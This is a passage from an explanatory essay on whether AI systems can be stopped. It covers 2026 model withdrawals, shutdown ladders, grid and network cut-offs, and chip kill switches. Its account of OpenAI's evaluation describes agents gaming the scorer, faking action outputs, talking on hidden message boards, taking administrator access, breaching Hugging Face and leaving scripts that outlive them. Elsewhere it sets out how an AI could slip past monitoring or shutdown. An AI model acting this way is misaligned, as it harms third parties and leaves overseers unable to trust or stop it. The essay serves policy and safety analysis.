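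China's ban on Bitcoin mining is good evidence that Bitcoin can survive the sudden loss of half its computing power. It is weaker evidence that nobody could stop Bitcoin, because China acted alone and closed the mines without destroying the machines, and other governments let the owners run them again. People also earn money by running Bitcoin. Far fewer would have been willing to restart a distributed program that cost them money and earned them nothing.

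Bitcoin also has shared parts. In March 2013, a new version of its program accepted a block that the older version rejected, and the ledger split in two. Developers persuaded the operators of large mining groups to return to the old version. Because those operators controlled so much of the mining, the network was following one ledger again within hours. A few people had agreed on a change that affected a worldwide system supposedly run by nobody. But they were repairing it, and would have had good financial reasons to refuse a request to shut it down.

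### Whether AI is like a computer virus

Any owner can unplug an infected computer, and the Morris worm has been gone for decades. Conficker lasted because hundreds of thousands of owners didn't know or care that they had it, and nobody with the authority to disconnect those computers thought it worth the trouble. Druzin and colleagues compare copies of a superintelligent AI to a computer virus. This comparison is often used to argue that nobody could unplug an AI because it would spread like a virus and nobody can unplug viruses, but the claim about viruses is too strong.

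The comparison holds in some respects. People can copy weights exactly, as they can a virus. If copies spread to machines with many owners in many countries, removing them would probably be slow, as it was with Conficker, and police would need permission from many courts, as with PlugX. Anyone with a private copy could also bring the program back after a successful clean-up, as happened with Emotet.

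Large models differ from worms mainly in their size and the hardware they need. WannaCry took up about 3.5 megabytes, while Mistral Large 4 takes up 1,050 gigabytes, 300,000 times as much. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would send WannaCry in less than two seconds and Large 4 in nearly five days. A worm also runs on almost any machine of the right type and uses so little of its capacity that the owner may not notice for years. A large model needs accelerators, which few of the 17 million devices in the Dutch case would have had. Owners of expensive accelerators usually notice when somebody else is using them.

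An AI agent is closer to a peer-to-peer botnet if its copies run on small models that fit on a laptop. If all its copies rely on a model in a data centre, it is more like an ordinary botnet with a central server. If the model's host closed the agent's accounts, the agent might have a list of other models to try, as Conficker had a list of addresses, and the people stopping it would need to cut off its access to those models as well.

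In one respect, the comparison may make AI look easier to stop than it would be. Sality kept the same weakness for 20 years because its author couldn't update the program. A capable AI system might notice that investigators were replacing its peers and change how its copies communicated. StealC's operators rebuilt in less than five months, and a system that could write its own software might do so faster. None of these cases involved a program that redesigned itself, so they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to stop one that did.

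### Which cases become famous

People write mostly about worms that caused trouble for a long time, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how hard worms are to stop. Suppose criminals release 1,000 worms, of which 950 die out within a week and 50 take years to stop. If journalists cover 40 of the worms that take years to stop and 10 of the others, 80% of the worms a reader hears about will have taken years to stop, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

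Counts that include obscure botnets provide a little evidence about takedowns. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious internet traffic, found 30% fewer botnet command servers in January to June 2026, after two consecutive periods of growth. But this fall doesn't measure how often takedowns work, because operators may have closed some servers themselves or moved to methods that need fewer of them.

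Announcements of takedowns are biased the other way. The police and companies that carried out an operation usually write them, often within days, before anyone knows whether the botnet will return. For example, Plume's *Industry Takedown of Botnet Hidden in More Than 1.3 Million TV Set-Top* (2026) gave a forecast on 2 November by Google, one of the participants, that the operation would cut criminals off from at least 10 million further devices. Someone writing about StealC in July 2026 could have counted it as a success. Emotet came back after nearly ten months, and in mid-November 2026 the Sality operation was only eleven weeks old.

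Case histories are better for testing whether something is impossible than for estimating how often it succeeds. One success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can disrupt a network that has no central server, and attempts against both GameOver Zeus and Sality succeeded. To estimate the success rate, researchers would need to list botnets before anyone knew how the attempts against them would end, then follow each one for years.

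## AI systems that were stopped or withdrawn in 2026

An AI developer normally knows which machines run its models and has the authority to turn them off, whereas people whose computers join a botnet rarely know what those computers are running. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how much this knowledge and authority help in stopping a system. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers on the day it received a government order. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI began stopping them eight days later.

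### Withdrawing Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It reportedly came after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

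The government had ordered Anthropic to stop the service only for foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable record of which accounts belonged to them, so it stopped the service for American customers too.

McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the suspension began on the day of the order and affected customers worldwide. That was much faster than the two weeks Anthropic had needed in 2025 to get a bug fix to all its outlets. The government didn't need to reach any machines itself, because Anthropic and its cloud providers had all the authorised copies.

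Some American organisations reportedly received permission on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access through its own services on 1 July. McCann expected access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

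The suspension ended customers' access but did not necessarily stop the models. A customer who gets an error message can't tell whether the model has been unloaded from its chips or is still running for Anthropic's own staff. The quick return of access shows that Anthropic had kept the weights.

### An evaluation that OpenAI paused and restarted

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI gave its tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

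According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some are probably impossible, and agents given one of these often looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages on a shared service that supplied them with software, and they used it to communicate with each other.

OpenAI had two chances to stop the agents before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool flagged their activity on OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took down the shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which wiped the message board.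 It also paused some evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The first new agents started at about 21:00 UTC, and by 16:01 UTC the next day they had a new message board. OpenAI notes that the research model had been trained while an earlier board was in use. Wiping the board removed the messages but didn't change the model's weights, so the model kept whatever it had learned about using such boards when OpenAI restarted it on the same kind of task.

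### How Hugging Face ended the attack

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, including some related to the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' interest in the site. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

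They first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues used software to identify the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that day. They think an outside process probably killed the agents, because so many were unlikely to have used up their computing budgets at once, but they couldn't find out what it was. OpenAI's report doesn't mention it.

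Whatever its cause, this partial shutdown didn't end the attack. That afternoon, the remaining agents collected more passwords and keys from Hugging Face machines in four regions. Shortly after midnight, they downloaded private source code. Activity had fallen a great deal, but the attack could continue without its main coordinators.

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the stolen credentials, fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in and rebuilt the affected machines. It had noticed the attack when an AI-assisted monitoring system connected several suspicious signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

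Matching records from both sides are good evidence that the attack ended then. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues found that several agents noted in their transcripts that their keys had stopped working, and that one posted a message to tell the others.

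But Hugging Face had ended only the agents' access to its systems. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, and three days later Hugging Face still didn't know which language model was behind the attack. Ending the agents' access was fencing, and it worked without Hugging Face knowing who was running them, because it needed to change only its own access controls and rebuild its own machines.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. A rule removing all such models from circulation would also have taken away the tool Hugging Face relied on.

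### From the alarm to the stop

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, at 12:03, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual requests inside the company's research network. Nobody had yet connected the requests with Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

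In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. They also took full control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection the next day.

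| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | First security alert; OpenAI leaves the evaluation running |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from inside Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
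| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown |
| 19 July, 12:03 | New alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks new runs |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and inference for the research model and its derivatives |
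| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version |

The agents had been reaching the internet for eleven and a half days when the July alert came, about fifty times as long as OpenAI then took to begin stopping them. OpenAI doesn't say when the last run ended. Faster shutdown tools would have made little difference during those eleven days, because nobody was trying to stop the agents yet.

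OpenAI now plans to use software to monitor the models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It's also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert, much as a lease expires if nobody renews it.

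OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly, but OpenAI is judging a known case in hindsight. It doesn't say how often the monitoring raises false alarms, though a false alarm here usually only interrupts a test.

### Finding every version of the model

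Many things that the agents had made remained after the evaluation stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They set ExploitGym to fail whenever anyone tried to start it. OpenAI also cut the research environment's outgoing network connections and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

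By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work using the research model's family had been shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family that had been receiving little traffic.

The report of 23 July was therefore wrong, even though OpenAI controlled the machines and had good reason to look carefully. The missing checkpoint is the kind of uncatalogued copy that the Second Thoughts essay raised as a concern with GPT-4. It did no known harm, but a shutdown order based on OpenAI's list from 23 July would have left it running, and neither a faster order nor a more reliable network would have prevented that.

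OpenAI kept the weights but moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It told the outside investigators that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". People at OpenAI can presumably still restore the model, so the company's rules and control of the keys keep it stopped.

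GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, stayed on sale. OpenAI says the commercial version has safeguards that were missing in the test, and the incident did not interrupt its products. The stop was selective, and it was easy to carry out because OpenAI's records showed which model each job was using. Picking out the agents that had misbehaved would have been much harder, since about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the board, and reading their transcripts took the outside investigators days.

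| What people stopped | Stopped? | Kept stopped? | Erased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes; internal use unknown | For 19 days, with an earlier exception for some users of Mythos 5 | No |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, early July | Some of them | For about two days | No |
| The agents' access to Hugging Face | Yes | No known return | Hugging Face removed the agents' programs from its machines, but had no access to the model |
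| ExploitGym at OpenAI, from 19 July | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, as of OpenAI's August report | No |
| The internal research model and its relatives | Yes, according to OpenAI, once it found the last version | Yes, as of the August report | No |

### What outsiders checked

Most of what is known about the shutdown at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They produced the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents themselves, using data OpenAI supplied.

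Their work did not cover the events of 19 to 29 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and they list the company's response as out of scope. They couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. This is consistent with the model being off, but an outsider would have seen the same thing if a few people could still use it. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but has not published a separate CrowdStrike account of the shutdown.

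The agents' own records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded output of at least one action. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board on 19 July, when agents had administrator access to it. If an agent can edit the log, a lack of new entries is weak evidence that the agent has stopped. Hugging Face's cancelled credentials gave better evidence because they left a record on machines that a different company had rebuilt.

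Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though about 5% of the agents in the attack came from the same model. They caught it making mistakes and warn that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

### Programs on machines that OpenAI didn't control

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped models running on their own machines or on those of companies they had contracts with. Neither had to recover weights that had been copied to machines outside their control. OpenAI's report describes agents copying passwords, datasets and source code, but no agent copying a model's weights to another company's machines.

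Some smaller programs ran outside OpenAI's control. On 11 July, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public dataset every five seconds, carried out any new commands it found and uploaded the results. Agents also ran programs on a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI had no authority to stop these programs and didn't know about them at the time. Hugging Face removed the programs on its own machines and asked Modal to lock the agents out of the rented one.

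The script worked like a bot in an ordinary botnet. It could fetch and run commands, but a model in OpenAI's data centre decided what to do next. Removing either the script or the model was enough to stop the attack. These agents had put their commands on a site run by the company they were attacking, whereas the Kimwolf botnet later collected its commands from a public ledger that nobody could take down.

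Stopping the model wouldn't necessarily have stopped everything it had started. Some agents set up small programs that waited for the agent to submit its answer and then, once the agent was no longer running, sent information about the scoring back to the message board. A script that already had its instructions could also have carried them out without the model. Whoever shuts down an agent therefore also has to look for programs it left behind, including on other people's machines.

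On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the materials for forging administrator credentials in a storage area that anyone on the network could read. Agents involved in the earlier attack had left them there. The new agents used them to gain the access the earlier agents had had, and none of the earlier agents needed to be still running for this to work.

These agents were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being switched off. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs if the results might help the others. If they had been trying to survive, the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown would have mattered much more. At 100 megabytes a second, an agent could in principle copy about two terabytes in that time, enough for the weights of a model as large as Mistral Large 4. It would still have needed access to the weights and enough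 accelerators to run them.

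## Studies of cutting power, cutting networks and building in a switch

Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to stop their systems in 2026, and they or their cloud providers controlled the machines. A government would need other methods if a company refused to stop a system or had lost control of it. In a white paper that Brown University published in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting off the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

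| Rung | Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
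| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many private companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Cut off the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses machines abroad |

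Authorities would need to cut grid power only if the other shutdown methods had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may lack the means to act, the AI system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would coincide once in 10,000 cases. But they can't be treated as independent, because a capable AI system could bring about all four by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

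The paper's main example is the licensed hacking agent that a mid-sized firm runs beyond the developer's control. The agent presents the payments it extracts from victims as consulting fees. It also creates new credentials through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The remaining option is for the data centre's operator to act. If the operator refuses, a court can order it to, but this takes time. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the most realistic route and a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop".

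American emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, lets the Energy Department order power stations to run during an emergency. A 2025 Texas law does require new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment for remote disconnection, but the equipment is meant for power shortages, not for stopping a dangerous AI system.

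Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly start again elsewhere. Let T_d be the time people take to detect the problem, T_o the time they take to obtain and carry out an order, and T_m the time the system needs to start on other machines. Cutting the power at one site can stop the system only if

T_d + T_o < T_m

If detection takes more than eleven days, as it did at OpenAI, it hardly matters whether cutting the power takes a minute or an hour. But a system that can't obtain its own weights may never be able to move to other hardware, in which case even a slow court order would arrive in time.

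### Why a data centre keeps running without the grid

Electricity in a data centre normally reaches the machines through an uninterruptible power supply, which contains batteries. If the grid voltage drops, the batteries take over almost instantly. They often last only a few minutes, but diesel generators usually start within a minute and can run as long as they have fuel.

A 30-megawatt site uses 30,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour. Its generators burn about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 7,500 litres an hour, or 360,000 litres in two days. That is about ten large road tankers. If authorities cut the grid supply to a site with that much fuel, they would have to stop new deliveries and wait two days for it to shut down. Some AI companies generate their own electricity, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis, and may need the grid even less.

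On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the data centres' own protective equipment had moved them to backup power. Some of this equipment counts disturbances and, after three within a minute, keeps the data centre on backup power until a technician reconnects it by hand.

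The machines had only changed their source of electricity, though to the grid's operators this looked much like a mass shutdown. At 10 kilowatts per machine, 1,500 megawatts could power 150,000 eight-accelerator machines, but these sites also ran a lot of ordinary software. Colgan and colleagues likewise point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

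The sudden loss of demand also pushed up the grid's voltage and frequency, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Disconnecting many large data centres at once could therefore disturb the supply to other customers, so operators might need to disconnect them in stages.

Backup power sometimes fails, as it did at Google's London zone in October 2026, when the generators didn't start. Cutting the grid supply might therefore stop a site in minutes or leave it running for days, and officials outside the building may not know which will happen. Opening a breaker between the backup system and the machines is more reliable. Many data halls have an emergency power-off button for firefighters that disconnects the batteries as well as the grid. Someone with access to the building can use it without the utility's help, but it stops every customer's machines in the hall.

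### Disconnecting a site or a country

Internet carriers can isolate a data centre by withdrawing its routes or unplugging its cables. The processes inside keep running, but they can no longer reach bank accounts, other companies' machines or copies of themselves elsewhere. This works only if the carriers find every connection, including any mobile or satellite link.

Egypt's government ordered a nationwide internet shutdown during the protests of January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers withdrew their routes, and most Egyptian networks became unreachable in less than half an hour. One provider, Noor, stayed connected for about three more days. Service returned on 2 February. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, excluding lost sales and tourism.

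Egypt had only a few major providers, and they obeyed the same government. The worldwide internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks in countries that often don't cooperate. A global shutdown would also remove the usual way of coordinating a response, a problem that slowed efforts to stop the Morris worm.

### Options against copies scattered around the world

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests further research on three last resorts against an AI system that has spread to personal computers: switching off parts of the electricity grid, damaging electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using cyber weapons that reach very large numbers of machines. It leaves open whether any of them would work.

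Cutting grid power would work better against home computers than against data centres, because few homes have generators. Laptops would last a few hours on their batteries. But the cut would also affect heating, refrigeration and water pumps, and any copy of the software set to start automatically would run again when the power returned.

In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer made a preliminary study of three strategies against an AI system that had spread worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and "tool AI", meaning specialised AI systems deployed to fight that system.

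A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which drives strong currents through wires and circuits below. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, and radiation from the explosion damaged several satellites.

Simple geometry gives a lower limit on how many explosions a worldwide attack would need. From height h above a planet of radius R, the area in direct line of sight is

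A = 2πR² × h / (R + h)

With R = 6,371 kilometres and h = 400 kilometres, A is about 15 million square kilometres, or a tenth of the Earth's land. Covering all the land would take more than ten explosions, because the circles would overlap and extend over the sea. The pulse weakens towards the edge of each circle, and shielded machines or disks in a metal cabinet might survive it. Anyone with a surviving copy and a working machine could start the system again. The pulse could also disable hospital equipment and power-station controls, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack.

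People have sent one program to remove another before. In August 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia, which deleted the Blaster worm from the computers it reached and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants. A program sent to remove an adaptable AI system would have a harder task and could cause similar damage. In most countries, its operators would also need legal permission to enter other people's machines.

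Prevention looks more promising than any of these weapons. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that cloud companies, financial services and online job sites verify their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines, move money or hire people. Like chip tracking, these checks have to be in place before the system spreads.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that laws in one country can't cover machines in another. She expects emergency overrides at several levels to help with some problems, but doesn't expect any single switch to deal with all of them.

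### Chips that need permission to run

Instead of cutting off a machine's electricity, authorities could require accelerators that stop unless somebody renews their permission. This would put a lease into the hardware, where software copied onto the machine could not simply leave out the check. A renewal could work as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority.
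2. If the authority wants the chip to keep working, it uses a secret key to sign a licence containing that number and a permitted amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into its circuits.
4. The chip works until it has used up the permitted amount, then stops until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The owner also can't extend a licence by changing a clock, because the licence is measured in operations. A chip running at its full speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days.

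An owner who has the chip can try to alter it. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes putting thousands of independent checking circuits on each chip, so that someone with laboratory equipment would have to defeat many of them.

Remote locks already exist on other equipment. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. According to CNN, the machines turned up in Chechnya but wouldn't start because they had been locked remotely. The people who had them were reportedly looking for experts to bypass the locks, and could still have sold the machines for parts.

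*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its lowest rating for technical readiness to controls built into AI chips and to tracking chips through their own hardware. It gives its highest rating to data-centre controls, including kill switches for the chips there, and to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. The ratings are preliminary estimates from 2025, but they suggest that a government that needs to act quickly should start with data centres. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country its chips were in.

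Chips already in use would also lack any new switch. The same paper cites a forecast that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. If every chip added in that time had a switch, the older chips would supply no more than a tenth of the total by the end. That would still be as much unrestricted computing as there was at the start, and someone with a copy of Mistral Large 4 could run it on eight of the older chips.

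### Attacks on the switch

Nvidia, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, opposes built-in switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. He argued that a permanent remote control would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to attack, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. He considers features such as remote wiping on a phone acceptable because the owner chooses whether to use them.

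Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may well prefer another supplier if an American agency can switch off their machines. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had questioned the company about alleged backdoors in chips it sold in China. But the security argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It let officials with legal authorisation recover the key to a conversation. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. One of the chip's checks had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try them all. A flawed shutdown switch can likewise fail to stop the people it targets while exposing everyone else to attack.

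How much an attacker can do depends on the design. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, anyone who steals the signing key can stop all of them. If chips need signed licences, a stolen key instead lets the thief keep unauthorised chips running. To stop other people's chips, an attacker has to block their renewals, and the length of the licence determines how quickly that takes effect. Suppose each chip asks for a new licence when half the old one remains:

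| Length of licence (illustration) | Longest wait for a chip to stop | Shortest interruption in licensing that stops any chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |

An hour-long licence is useful in an emergency, but half an hour of trouble at the licensing authority would also start to shut down machines at hospitals and banks. A 30-day licence gives engineers two weeks to repair the authority's systems, but it also lets a dangerous AI system keep running for up to a month.

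Dividing the signing key among several organisations removes the single point of failure. If there are n key holders and a licence needs signatures from k of them, an attacker must corrupt k holders to forge a licence or disable n − k + 1 to block one. With five holders and three required signatures, either attack takes three holders. If only two signatures are required, an attacker must disable four holders to block a licence but corrupt only two to forge one.

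Accidents are also a risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. An error in a system designed to stop chips could do comparable harm, and engineers might not be able to repair the chips remotely.

### Who could order a stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a working switch is only one part of stopping a machine, and that the law also has to settle who may use the switch, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts in that decision. Its example is Steven McCluskey, who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then pressed it, but McCluskey died ten days later.

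Those questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because anybody may press the button and the danger is visible. For an AI agent, the developer, the cloud company and the customer might each control a different part of the system, without any of them seeing all of it.

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where somebody could have stopped a system that produced deepfakes, fraud or biased scores, they usually lacked clear legal authority to do so. For vehicles and robots, they mostly lacked a technical means of doing so. These figures cover only reported harms, so they leave out systems that people stopped before anything went wrong, and they don't measure how often attempts to stop AI succeed.

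Perez also examined forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but doesn't specify who else may order a suspension. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

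The US government nevertheless got Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn worldwide in June 2026. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. As Perez notes, the government never published the order or stated its legal basis, and Anthropic disputed the need for it. The episode suggests that an order to a cooperative company can work far faster than the courts, but it is weak evidence of what the government could do if a company refused.

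Several proposals would create clearer powers in the United States:

| Proposal | Who could decide to stop a system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | The Department of Homeland Security | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | The company that develops it | One senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee after its introduction in September 2026 |
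| California's SB 1047 | The developer | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

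As described, the bill would miss some of the cases that prompted it or that experts worry about. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, so it might not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example probably wouldn't earn enough to be covered. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face lasted less than three days from their first theft of data to their removal, so a company could report a similar attack within the deadline long after it had ended.

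The Senate bill leaves the switch with the developer. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy sought to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Senator Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and he proposed a committee to study it. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

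The proposed ban on superintelligence goes furthest. The new department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a different party holds the White House.

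Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. The House bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep a working means of shutdown. But this depends on the company still having control, so it would do little if the only running copies were on other people's machines.

### Harm to people who depend on the system

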